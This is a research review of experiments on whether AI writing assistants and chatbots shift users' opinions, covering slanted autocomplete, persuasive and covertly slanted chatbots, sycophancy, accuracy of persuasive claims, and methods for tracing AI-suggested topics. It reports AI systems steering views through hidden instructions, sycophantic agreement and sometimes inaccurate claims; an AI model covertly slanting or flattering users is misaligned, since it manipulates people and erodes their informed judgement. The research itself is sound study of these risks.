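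Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that researchers distort their estimates when they select participants by something the treatment could have affected. Dropping everyone who guessed the study's purpose would be an example, because people who saw slanted suggestions had more reason to guess it.

Researchers can use opinions recorded weeks earlier to compare each non-acceptor with control participants who started from the same answer. Checking only whether non-acceptors moved from their own baseline could mislead, because answers vary from day to day and people who give an extreme answer in one survey tend to give a milder one in the next. If most non-acceptors began firmly against the AI's position, their average would move towards it even if the AI had no effect. The control group's stable average doesn't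 rule this out, because upward and downward shifts across the whole group would cancel out.

Even a matched comparison can't account for every difference between people who accept suggestions and people who don't. Current evidence makes it plausible that merely seeing suggestions changes opinions, but doesn't establish it.

### How to test exposure alone

A better experiment would prevent participants from choosing whether to accept suggestions. One group would write alone, and a second would see the slanted suggestions with the tab key disabled and copying blocked. The groups would then be comparable, and any difference between them would come from exposure to the suggestions. A third group could see neutral suggestions under the same conditions, in case the interruptions themselves affect people's opinions. The researchers would also have to check whether participants retyped suggestions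 by hand.

This design would measure the effect of exposure on everyone, including people who would normally have accepted suggestions. To learn about those who wouldn't, researchers could first have all participants write about an unrelated topic with an ordinary assistant, note who accepts nothing, and then randomly assign everyone to groups. Because they would classify people before the treatment, they could compare those who accepted nothing in the treatment group with the same kind of people in the control group.

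These experiments need a manageable number of participants. An experiment needs about 16/d² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% threshold. For a d of 0.2, similar to the effect found in 2023, that is 400 people per group.

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, came fairly close to this design with 47 people who wrote about an O. Henry story. For some tasks, a panel beside the editor showed a complete AI answer or a list of key points. The researchers compared every response with the AI's text, including those by people who hadn't seen it, to learn how much similarity arises without exposure. Those who saw the complete answer wrote texts closer to it in wording and sentiment. But some of them reused its wording, and the researchers didn't measure opinions, so the result doesn't show whether exposure alone changes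 a view.

### How writing could change the writer's mind

Older psychological research found that getting people to write or say something can change what they believe. Williams-Ceci mentions three explanations, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | What would happen | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | The writer notices that her essay conflicts with her opinion and adjusts the opinion to match. | Tell some people which side to argue. They have an excuse for the conflict, so they should shift less. |
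| Self-perception | The writer has no firm opinion and infers one from what she wrote. | Measure beforehand how firm people's opinions are. Those with the weakest should shift most. |
| Biased scanning | The AI's reasons come to mind more easily when she is asked for her opinion. | Have some people list reasons for both sides before they answer. They should shift less. |

The experiment with a disabled tab key would also help distinguish these three explanations. Dissonance and self-perception both depend on what the person wrote, while biased scanning requires only that the person read and remembered the suggestions. If people's opinions moved but their essays remained as balanced as the control group's, biased scanning would explain the shift best.

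If people who accept none of the AI's suggestions still shift their views, the cause remains unclear, because they may still write a more slanted essay in their own words. In logs of 1,291 writing sessions, Bhat and colleagues found that the topics of suggestions tended to appear in text that people had typed themselves.

Jakesch and colleagues considered two more explanations. One is that the assistant convinced people with good arguments. The researchers thought this couldn't be the whole explanation, because the essays leaned towards the AI's side from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should build up gradually. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a single good argument can work immediately. The other explanation is that people deferred to the assistant as an expert. Only 15% of those who disagreed with it said it lacked knowledge or expertise, but in their comments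 participants didn't seem to feel obliged to go along with it.

### Do ordinary assistants shift views?

The experiments with slanted assistants show what a company or government could do if it wanted to influence writers. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of a normal product, because most people don't write with an assistant that someone has secretly instructed to oppose the death penalty.

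Ordinary models have slants. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the original meaning. The models still changed the strength of the opinions. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for instance, made the posts it improved more favourable to every topic tested except atheism. Models from different companies mostly leaned the same way. Asking a model for its opinion is an unreliable way to find its slant, since the models gave favourable opinions of atheism when asked directly but tended to make other people's posts less favourable to it. Anyone who tests an unmodified assistant should therefore measure the slant of its suggestions.

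People often accept such changes. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political questions and then edit an AI's version until it reflected their opinion. The AI was an unmodified Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o. Readers judged the writers' opinions as more extreme in the AI versions, by 4.5 points out of 100, but the writers edited only 23% of these versions. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of these they said it expressed their opinion better. In a follow-up with 669 people, warnings about such distortions didn't reliably change how often they edited or preferred the AI's version.

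A writer who approves a more extreme paragraph may now hold more extreme views, or she may just like how well it reads. Röttger and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement before they wrote. Asking again at the end and comparing the answers with those of people who never saw an AI version would show which explanation is right.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them an unmodified GPT-4o mini to use however they liked. Among those who had it write much of their essay, the share of neutral essays was 69% higher than in the control group. The essays of people who used it lightly or only for advice resembled the control group's.

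Participants chose how much to use the assistant, so the results don't establish that consulting an AI is harmless as long as one does the writing. The same problem arises with people who accept no suggestions. Those who handed over the writing may have had no strong opinion about money in the first place. Comparing all 55 with the 45 in the control group would avoid this problem, but it would still measure the essays and not what people believed.

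None of these three studies measured a view shift, and a small one would be hard to detect. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the complete suggestions supported the intended side and at most 6% opposed it, a difference of about 80 percentage points. If an ordinary assistant's suggestions split 55 to 45, the difference would be only 10 points. If the view shift were proportional to the slant, d would fall from 0.22 to about 0.03, and an experiment would need nearly 18,000 people per group to detect it reliably. Proportionality is only a guess, and this estimate doesn't account for people using their assistants far more than once. Researchers could make a shift easier to detect by first finding the topics on which a popular assistant's suggestions are most slanted.

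## Measuring whether conversation with a chatbot shifts views

The essay writer could have asked a chatbot about closing the town centre and never written about it. If the conversation changed her mind, a detector would have no text to examine. Researchers can still detect an average change in views by asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation.

The results depend heavily on the chatbot's instructions. In most experiments, researchers told the chatbot to persuade people. In some, they gave it a slant that its users didn't know about. Only a few tested the kind of chatbot most people use, an ordinary assistant with no instructions about which side to take.

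### How the experiments work

A typical experiment has five steps, though some leave out the last.

1. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. Software assigns them at random to discuss that issue with a chatbot or to chat with one about something unrelated.
3. They talk for about ten minutes.
4. They rate the same statement again.
5. The researchers ask them once more, weeks or months later.

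Asking people for their views before the conversation as well as after it makes small shifts easier to detect. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) twice asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. In the control group, which didn't talk to an AI, the two answers correlated at 0.94. The first answer accounts for about 88% of the variation in the second (0.94² ≈ 0.88), so an experiment that adjusts for it may need only about an eighth as many participants as one that doesn't. The drawback, as in the autocomplete experiments, is that people may stick to an answer they have just given, so the researchers placed the question among others about social media and climate change.

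The adjusted shift is:

shift = (A₁ − A₀) − b(B₁ − B₀)

A₁ and A₀ are the average ratings after the conversation in the chatbot group and the control group, B₁ and B₀ are the averages before it, and b is how strongly a person's first rating predicts the second. Suppose the chatbot group went from 41 to 54, the control group went from 40 to 40.2, and b is 0.9. The shift is (54 − 40.2) − 0.9 × (41 − 40), or 12.9 points. These averages are invented, but 12.9 points is the effect Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured for AI across three studies of attitudes in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They used a fuller version of the formula that also adjusts for the issue and for people who took part several times.

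The control groups in those studies chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) instead gave its control groups an unrelated video or a blank page, so its estimate also includes any effect of simply talking to an AI.

### Chatbots told to persuade

Costello, Pennycook and Rand published the best-known early experiment in 2024. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against it. *Just the Facts* (2026) repeated the experiment, removing one element at a time to see which ones mattered. The drop in belief came mainly from the facts, and a single message tailored to the person also reduced belief. One control group discussed something irrelevant with an AI, to check whether belief would have fallen anyway.

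Later experiments measured political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a leading candidate in the American, Canadian or Polish election. In the American experiment, a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*.

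| Experiment | People and models | Shift soon afterwards | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | 2,190 Americans; GPT-4 Turbo | Belief fell by about 20% of its initial level | No visible fading after two months |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 76,977 people in the UK; 19 models | 8.6 to 11.8 points for the newest models in the third study | 36% to 42% after one month, for GPT-4o |
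| Lin and colleagues | Over 2,000 people in the American experiment | 3.9 points among likely Trump voters, from the pro-Harris chatbot | About a third after more than a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 4,055 people in the studies of attitudes; six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

An opinion about a presidential candidate is probably harder to change than one about an unfamiliar policy, so the rows aren't a ranking of models.

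Instructions and training made a large difference. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a model told to provide facts and evidence shifted views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring arguments to what the model knew about the person added less than a point.

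Hackenburg and colleagues compared how much AI and people shifted strangers' opinions in text chats. Random members of the public shifted opinions by 4.7 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3. The AI shifted them more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and had spent about eight hours on paid research. Coaching the debaters with a tool built around the AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

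The AI lost its lead when the researchers slowed it to the debaters' typing speed and limited its replies to about 50 words. Its usual replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The researchers think much of the AI's advantage came from giving more information, though they can't tell whether each extra claim helps or whether a longer list makes a case look stronger.

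A shift on a rating scale may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations raised the share of people signing a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but the conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Studies of whether a chatbot affects donations or votes therefore have to measure those actions directly.

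### How long the shifts last

Most of the political shifts faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues. About 14% of the AI's effect remained (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3 points), while the effect of human persuaders had become too small to detect. In a separate test with a real £1 bonus, AI initially raised donations to a charity by 21 pence relative to the control group. About four and a half months later, the researchers found no effect on a new donation.

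One possible reason the effects of the conspiracy dialogues lasted so much better is that people keep encountering arguments about taxes or immigration but seldom hear a new argument for a particular conspiracy theory. A correction about a checkable event may also be easier to remember than a reason to favour a policy. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the follow-up periods also differed.

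In one small experiment, the measured effect of a persuasive chatbot conversation was larger two weeks later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used an index of how far people's moral judgements moved in the direction the chatbot intended. The average was 0.087 after a persuasive conversation and −0.020 after a neutral one, a difference of 0.107. Two weeks later the averages were 0.158 and 0.030, a difference of 0.128. The experiment had only about 50 participants, so the increase could easily be due to chance, but the later result is some evidence that the effect hadn't disappeared.

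Most experiments involve one or two conversations, while many people use a chatbot every week. Repetition might make a shift in views last longer, or people might grow tired of the same arguments. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants' uptake of a chatbot's advice rose slightly from session to session (d = 0.08). This suggests that their trust grew, but doesn't show that changes in opinion accumulate.

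### Chatbots with a hidden slant

Lin's participants knew that the chatbot was arguing for a side (Nature Asia, 2025), so they could allow for its slant, whereas users of a secretly slanted assistant get no warning.

In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), American Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot, without knowing which. The researchers added hidden text to each message, such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" (quoted in PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*). Participants' opinions and their choices in a budgeting task moved towards the chatbot's side, whichever party they supported. But the topics included covenant marriages and the Lacey Act of 1900, on which few people have firm opinions. The same slant might have less effect on opinions about abortion.

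*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) also found that budget choices among 336 people changed when a chatbot framed public spending around particular values. However, 178 people dropped out, some because they hadn't completed the required six exchanges. If the framing affected who dropped out, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

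Frantzi and colleagues told GPT-4o to maintain a position on feminism, but not to persuade anyone, in spoken conversations of about ten minutes. On a scale from 0 to 10, opinions moved 0.96 points towards the model's position when it held that feminism had not gone far enough, but only 0.38 points when it held that feminism had gone too far. The model engaged with the reasons of people who disagreed in 83% of conversations when defending the first position, but in 25% when defending the second. The researchers acknowledge that good arguments for the second position may be scarcer. Whatever the reason, testing one slant gives a poor estimate of what the opposite slant would do.

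There is less evidence on hidden slants than on open persuasion, although the autocomplete experiments support the same conclusion. The evidence on hidden slants comes mostly from short sessions with older models.

### Ordinary assistants

Frantzi and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without giving it a position. Opinions still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough", with a margin of error of about 0.27. The shift was larger for people who initially disagreed with that view, growing by about 0.12 points for each point closer to "too far" they started. Someone who began at 8 would therefore move roughly 0.7 points further in that direction than someone who began at 2.

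This is good evidence that a chatbot can influence people without being instructed to. But it covers only one topic and a model that OpenAI has since retired. The control group recorded their own views aloud and heard no reply, so the result doesn't show whether an ordinary person or a radio discussion would have had a similar effect.

Hewitt and colleagues ran a much broader experiment, with six models from 2025 and 65 policy proposals. Ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on American politics and 1.30 points on AI policy, in either direction. These figures would be misleading as estimates of influence. If people's answers changed at random between the two surveys, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the average change would be about 0.96 points even if the chatbot had no effect. The evidence of influence is that views changed significantly less among people who chatted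 about travel.

People can also change their minds after asking a simple factual question. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which popular chatbots' summaries of historical events modestly shifted readers' social and political opinions, even though the chatbots weren't instructed to persuade. Even an accurate summary must leave things out, and the choice of what to include may favour one side. Participants read the summaries without having a conversation, so the result is closer to the effect of an article.

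The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from *Directional AI Advice* (2026), which randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot. They reported less intention to follow medical advice, less smooth communication with their physicians and lower overall satisfaction. The paper attributes the direction of these changes to cautious guardrails that developers had trained into the AI. A commercial assistant can therefore push people in a particular direction even when nobody has chosen a side on the question they ask.

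Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. The researchers compared everyone who was offered it with everyone who wasn't, which preserved the random assignment. They estimated that the effects on users were about five times as large. This estimate assumes that the offer had no effect on patients who ignored it. It also applies only to patients who would use the chatbot if offered it, and they may be more worried or more sceptical of doctors than the rest.

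Based on these experiments, ordinary assistants probably shift some opinions, usually by less than a chatbot told to persuade does. The experiments don't establish how large the shift is for most everyday questions, and there is little evidence on how long it lasts.

### When the chatbot agrees with its user

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells users what they want to hear or praises them excessively.

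Suppose 50 residents rate their support for closing the town centre at 7 out of 10 and another 50 rate theirs at 3. Each resident discusses the closure with a chatbot that praises their reasons. The supporters rise to 8 and the opponents fall to 2. The average is still 5 and nobody has changed sides, but the two groups are now 6 points apart instead of 4.

Counting people who change their stance also misses those who become surer of what they already thought, as *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) points out. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 33% for one that reinforced their view and 31% for a balanced one. By this measure, the reinforcing chatbot looks about as influential as the balanced one, but its users may have become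 more confident in their views. The comparison is also imprecise because the study had only 83 participants.

Researchers can test this better by analyzing supporters and opponents separately and measuring whether each group moved further from the middle of the scale than control participants who started from the same answer. They should also ask how confident people are, because someone who starts at 10 can't give a higher rating.

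Hewitt and colleagues found that the standard deviation of opinions rose by 0.11 points on American politics and 0.10 on AI policy after the policy conversations, whereas it had fallen in the deliberative polls. They suggest sycophancy might be the reason, but didn't test this. The difference from the control group was also uncertain (p = 0.07), so the experiment gives only weak evidence that ordinary chatbots harden opinions.

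Evidence about personal disputes is stronger, because researchers controlled how sycophantic the chatbot was. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. Some read a reply to an invented dilemma, and others discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who got sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The researchers checked that their sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, so the result is relevant to ordinary use.

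Frantzi and colleagues, by contrast, found no association between sycophancy and opinion change. But 98% of the conversations with no assigned position contained sycophancy, leaving almost none without it for comparison, and the researchers hadn't assigned it at random. Their analysis also tracked changes in people's positions on the scale, not in their certainty. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats confidence as a separate outcome and cites earlier work suggesting that sycophantic models increase it.

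### Whether people end up better informed

The same technique can spread truth or falsehood. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI persuaded people to reject conspiracy theories and others in which it persuaded people to adopt them. A shift in opinion therefore doesn't show whether someone has learned anything, so researchers need to ask separate questions about facts.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with search engines by asking 2,858 people such questions. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in these trials belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, even when the chatbot was told to be more persuasive.

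However, persuasive chatbots can be much less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* rated 81% of more than 466,000 chatbot claims as accurate. For the most persuasive version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised facts and evidence. The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it produced more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

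Users are poor judges of whether a chatbot's information is accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.05) between how much of a persuader's information was false and how strongly people suspected it of lying. People's sense of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones, so asking users whether a conversation was informative can't replace checking the claims.

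### How much happens outside experiments?

Sceptics doubt that these results reveal much about real politics. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that persuasion requires a person first to receive a message and then to accept it. Experiments pay people to receive the message. In Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?*, the researcher Ethan Porter notes that it is hard to get people to engage with such chatbots outside experiments.

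Participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* could have left with their full fee after two exchanges but stayed for an average of seven, so payment doesn't fully explain why they kept talking. However, they had already agreed to take a survey, which most voters would not do. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimated cost per persuaded voter of $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning, but traditional methods currently reach large numbers of people more effectively.

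Past research also gives reason to expect small effects. Hackenburg and colleagues cite 59 randomized experiments in which political advertisements had little effect, regardless of their message or audience. If a campaign offered a chatbot to everyone, 17% used it, as in the medical experiment, and it shifted each user by 12.9 points, the average shift across everyone would be 2.2 points. If only 14% of that lasted, 0.3 points would remain months later. That might still matter in a close election, but the immediate effect on paid participants would be a misleading estimate of it.

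The objection about attention is much weaker for ordinary assistants. Their users arrive with a question and want to read the answer, so nobody has to recruit them. The size of the shift in views is still uncertain for these assistants, since the large estimates come from models told to persuade.

As in the autocomplete experiments, participants may also be trying to please the researchers. The fading of the effect supports this a little, but the 1.9 points that remained after months are hard to explain that way. Real donations are also harder to dismiss as attempts to please than ratings are, although giving away part of a £1 bonus costs participants little.

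It is less clear how much the conversation itself adds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it wrote, so the message alone had about two thirds of the effect. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which conversation worked no better than a single basic argument. The experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* were much larger, but a chatbot can deliver far more than 200 words in nine minutes. Giving the control group an article with as many facts as the conversation would show whether people respond to the exchange or to the amount of information.

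## Tracing AI-suggested topics in text people wrote themselves

A person's opinion can stay the same while the reasons behind it change. Ben, one of the five invented residents, gave the same rating with and without a chatbot, but his main reason changed from disabled access to lost trade. To find such changes in real writers, researchers need a record of the topics the AI showed the writer and the topics in the text the writer then typed. Searching for shared wording isn't enough, because "my shop would close" and "a decline in retail footfall" are about the same topic but share no words.

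Bhat and colleagues built such a record from the logs of the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which GPT-3 suggested sentences for or against social media.

### Following a topic from the screen to the page

The method has six steps.

1. Clean the logs. Of 1,506 sessions, the researchers kept 1,291: 462 without AI, 423 with the favourable assistant and 406 with the critical one.
2. Cut each assisted session into bursts, meaning the text a person wrote between two pauses, and pair each burst with the suggestions that followed it.
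3. Separate the words the writer accepted from the AI from the self-written text.
4. Draw up a list of topics. GPT-3.5 gave up to three topic labels to each sentence in 30% of the essays and suggestions. Software sorted several thousand labels into 40 clusters, and two researchers merged and split these by hand until they had 20 topics, such as privacy, misinformation and mental health.
5. Label the text. GPT-4o divided the bursts and suggestions into segments and assigned each segment to one of the 20 topics or to none.
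6. For every writer and every topic, count the suggestions seen and the words written, first in the whole essay and then in the self-written text alone.

Each assisted writer therefore contributes 20 rows of data, one per topic, and the researchers looked across all the rows for a relationship between the suggestions and the writing.

The list of twenty topics is coarse. For example, "Addiction and distraction" covers both a teenager who scrolls late into the night and an office worker who checks messages in meetings. If the AI suggests the first and a person writes about the second, the method counts a match, even though the two ideas are rather different. However, the list seems to omit few topics. After checking 166 unlabelled segments by hand, the researchers estimated that only 4.7% of the data concerned a real topic missing from the list.

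### How much of the suggested topics reached the essays

The associations were weaker in self-written text than in whole essays, but they didn't disappear.

| Measure | Whole essay | Self-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Odds that a topic appears if the writer saw a suggestion on it, compared with seeing none | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |
| Additional words on a topic for each suggestion seen | 4.43 | 1.95 |
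| Additional share of the text for each additional percentage point of the suggestions | 0.64 points | 0.24 points |

The odds of something are the number of people who do it divided by the number who don't. Suppose that 100 writers never see a suggestion about loneliness, and 20 of them write about it anyway. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.65 gives 0.41, which corresponds to about 29 writers in 100. Multiplying by 3.97 gives 0.99, or about 50 in 100. (The starting figure of 20 is the same in both cases, because a writer who saw no suggestion about loneliness had no AI text about it to accept.)

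The increase implied by an odds ratio of 1.65 depends on how many people would have written about the topic anyway. In this example the share rises from 20% to 29%, which is 46% more, not 65% more. If half the writers would have raised loneliness anyway, the same odds ratio would mean a rise from 50% to 62%.

Much of the whole-essay result is unsurprising, because accepting a suggested sentence about loneliness adds that topic to the essay. The self-written column excludes accepted sentences. Each suggestion was associated with 4.43 additional words, of which people typed 1.95 (44%) themselves.

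However, self-written text can come from people who also accepted AI suggestions. On average, assisted writers took about 31% of their essay from the AI. A writer might accept a sentence about addiction and then type two of her own about her brother's phone. Those two sentences count as self-written, even though she wrote them to go with the AI's. Suggestions that someone retyped by hand could also count as self-written.

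The logs contain separate evidence that people spent time on the suggestions. Suggestions were on screen for an average of 109 to 112 seconds per essay. The control group had no suggestions, so the researchers worked out when they would have appeared and estimated that they would have been on screen for only 72 seconds. They treated the difference, about 40 seconds, as the minimum time writers spent considering suggestions. Assisted writers finished only about 7.5% sooner than the control group, even though the AI had supplied nearly a third of their text.

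### What the writers remembered

For the interviews, 19 people wrote with a slanted assistant and then watched a replay of their own session. The interviewer paused the replay where suggestions had appeared and asked what they had been thinking.

Bhat and colleagues concluded that many of the writers had shifted from working out what they thought about social media to deciding whether they agreed with the suggested sentence. They call this reactive writing. One participant described pausing to compose the next thought, then reading the suggestion that appeared instead. This participant eventually typed fast to keep suggestions from appearing. Others found it easier to judge a finished sentence than to think of one.

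Several writers described topics they hadn't planned to cover. One said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own. Another had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong".

Rejecting a suggestion didn't always end its influence. Two participants felt moved to argue back, and one of them wrote about the suggested topic from the opposite side. Measuring only opinion would show this writer moving away from the AI and miss its influence on the choice of topic, which a measure of topics would detect.

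Participants still felt in control because they could reject, edit or delete anything. One noticed having drifted from a neutral position but was comfortable with that because the text would have been easy to take back. Participants controlled which suggestions stayed in the essay but not which topics the assistant raised, and Bhat and colleagues think most of the influence comes from the choice of topics.

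The interviews make the numbers easier to believe, but they can't show how common this influence is. An interviewer who asks "What did the suggestion make you think?" assumes that it made the person think something. And a participant who says she would never have thought of hate speech on her own is guessing what she would have written without the suggestion.

### Did the suggestion or the writer choose the topic?

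GPT-3 based each suggestion on what the person had already typed. Suppose a writer types that her brother can't put his phone down. The model suggests a sentence about addiction, but she ignores it and writes her next planned point, which is also about addiction. The log then contains a suggestion about addiction followed by her own text on the same topic, even though her writing influenced the suggestion rather than the other way around.

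Researchers could reduce this problem by counting only topics that appeared in a suggestion before the writer mentioned them. Even then, after a paragraph about teenagers, the model might suggest self-esteem when the writer would have raised it anyway.

Topic popularity and session length can also produce this pattern without any influence. An obvious topic, such as keeping in touch with friends and family, is likely to come up often in both suggestions and essays, whoever writes them. The only predictor in the published models is the suggestions, so the models compare popular topics with rare ones as well as comparing writers with each other. A person who writes for ten minutes also has more time to see suggestions than one who writes for three, and produces more words on most topics.

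The margins of error are probably also too narrow. The reported range for the odds ratio of 1.65 is 1.50 to 1.82. The model formulas given don't account for 20 rows coming from the same person, so they seem to overstate how much information the data contain.

The figures for self-written text could also understate the AI's influence, because a writer who accepts a good suggested sentence about privacy may not bother to write her own.

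Bhat and colleagues describe the work as "not strictly causal", but part of it compares people who were randomly assigned the favourable assistant, the critical one or none. Essays written with the critical assistant gave more space to addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group's did, while essays written with the favourable one gave more to global connections. Because assignment was random, what people typed first can't explain these differences between the groups.

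This comparison is good evidence that the assistants changed what the essays were about, but it covers whole essays, including sentences accepted from the assistants, so it doesn't isolate the text people wrote themselves. It also can't separate the effect of the assistants' topics from the effect of their slant, because the critical assistant made people's opinions of social media more critical, which gave them more reason to write about its harms.

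### Assigning topics at random

An experiment can avoid both the feedback from writer to AI and the mixture with opinion by assigning which topics the AI suggests. Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, did this with GPT-2, a 2019 model. They trained three versions on sentences from Airbnb hosts' profiles, so that one mostly suggested text about hobbies and interests, another about work and education, and the third about hospitality. Participants introduced themselves to potential guests with help from a randomly chosen version. The table gives the average number of words that 192 people wrote on each topic.

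| Assistant's favoured topic | Words on interests | Words on work | Words on hospitality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | 19.6 | 5.6 | 37.5 |
| Work | 7.3 | 14.3 | 28.8 |
| Hospitality | 10.2 | 6.2 | 40.7 |

People wrote two to three times as much about interests or work when the assistant favoured that topic. The effect on hospitality was smaller, probably because everyone expects a host to mention guests.

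These counts include words participants accepted from the assistant. After the researchers adjusted for those, the interest-biased assistant was still associated with 9.9 more words on interests than the work-biased one, down from 12.3. This suggests that merely seeing the suggestions had an effect. But participants chose how many words to accept, so the adjustment has the same weakness as comparing people who accepted nothing with a control group. The two people who coded the topics also knew which assistant each participant had used, which could have affected how they coded ambiguous passages.

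A better experiment would choose the suggested topics at random and count self-written text separately. Suppose 400 people write about closing the town centre. For each person, software picks two topics from a list of eight and makes suggestions only on those two, whatever the person types. Half the suggestions on each topic support the closure and half oppose it, so that the topic isn't tied to an opinion. Coders who don't know which topics the software picked then label the self-written text.

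About 100 people would draw disabled access. If 30 of them and 54 of the other 300 wrote about it in their own words, the shares would be 30% and 18%, an effect of 12 percentage points with a margin of error of about 10. Combining the results for all eight topics would give a more precise average. Researchers should compare people by the topics they drew rather than the suggestions they saw, because someone who types quickly to avoid suggestions sees fewer of them.

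The experiment could also detect topics that disappear, as Ben's did, if it included a control group that got no suggestions. If 26% of that group raised disabled access, compared with 18% of those who got suggestions on other topics, the suggestions would have displaced it for about eight people in every 100.

### Similarity to the AI's text

Topic tracing needs a list of topics and many labels. A simpler approach is to measure how similar a person's whole text is to the AI's. Welzel and Vincent measured similarity in four ways in their experiment on an O. Henry story. They set the AI answers in advance, so nothing a participant typed could have affected those answers.

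In one task, participants judged a character's decision, and some of them saw a complete AI answer beside the editor.

| Similarity to the AI answer | People who hadn't seen it | People who had |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.104 | 0.128 |
| Structure | 0.035 | 0.061 |
| Meaning | 0.670 | 0.707 |
| Sentiment | 0.070 | 0.147 |

The wording score is the number of distinct words that occur in both texts, divided by the number that occur in either. A score of 0.128 means that 12.8% of the words were shared, but 10.4% would have been shared even if nobody had seen the AI's answer, since both texts discuss the same characters in ordinary English. People therefore seem to have kept little of the AI's wording, though the score ignores word order and can't show how many phrases they copied. The structure score compares words in their dictionary form together with their part of speech, so it partly measures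 wording too. To compare sentiment, software classed sentences as positive, negative or neutral.

The difference in meaning was not statistically significant, which is a little surprising because people mostly reported taking ideas. Of the 37 participants who said they had used a suggestion in either task, 22 said it gave them direction and only 10 mentioned its wording. Embeddings may not have picked up the borrowed ideas because they summarise a whole text in one list of numbers. Two answers about the same story already have a high similarity score, and one borrowed argument hardly changes it. With about two dozen people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest difference.

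In the other task, people retold the ending from a different character's point of view. The AI gave them only a five-part structure and a suggested focus. Nearly all who saw this outline said they had used it, yet only the sentiment score rose significantly, from 0.011 to 0.036. Either people overstated their use of the outline or the scores missed most of it. The second seems more likely to me because a story can closely follow five bullet points without resembling their wording.

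Abdulhai and colleagues instead measured the position each essay on money and happiness took, using GPT-4o to class it as for, against or neutral. The 68.9% rise in neutral essays among heavy users, mentioned earlier, is relative. If 30% of the control group's essays had been neutral, the figure for heavy users would be about 51%.

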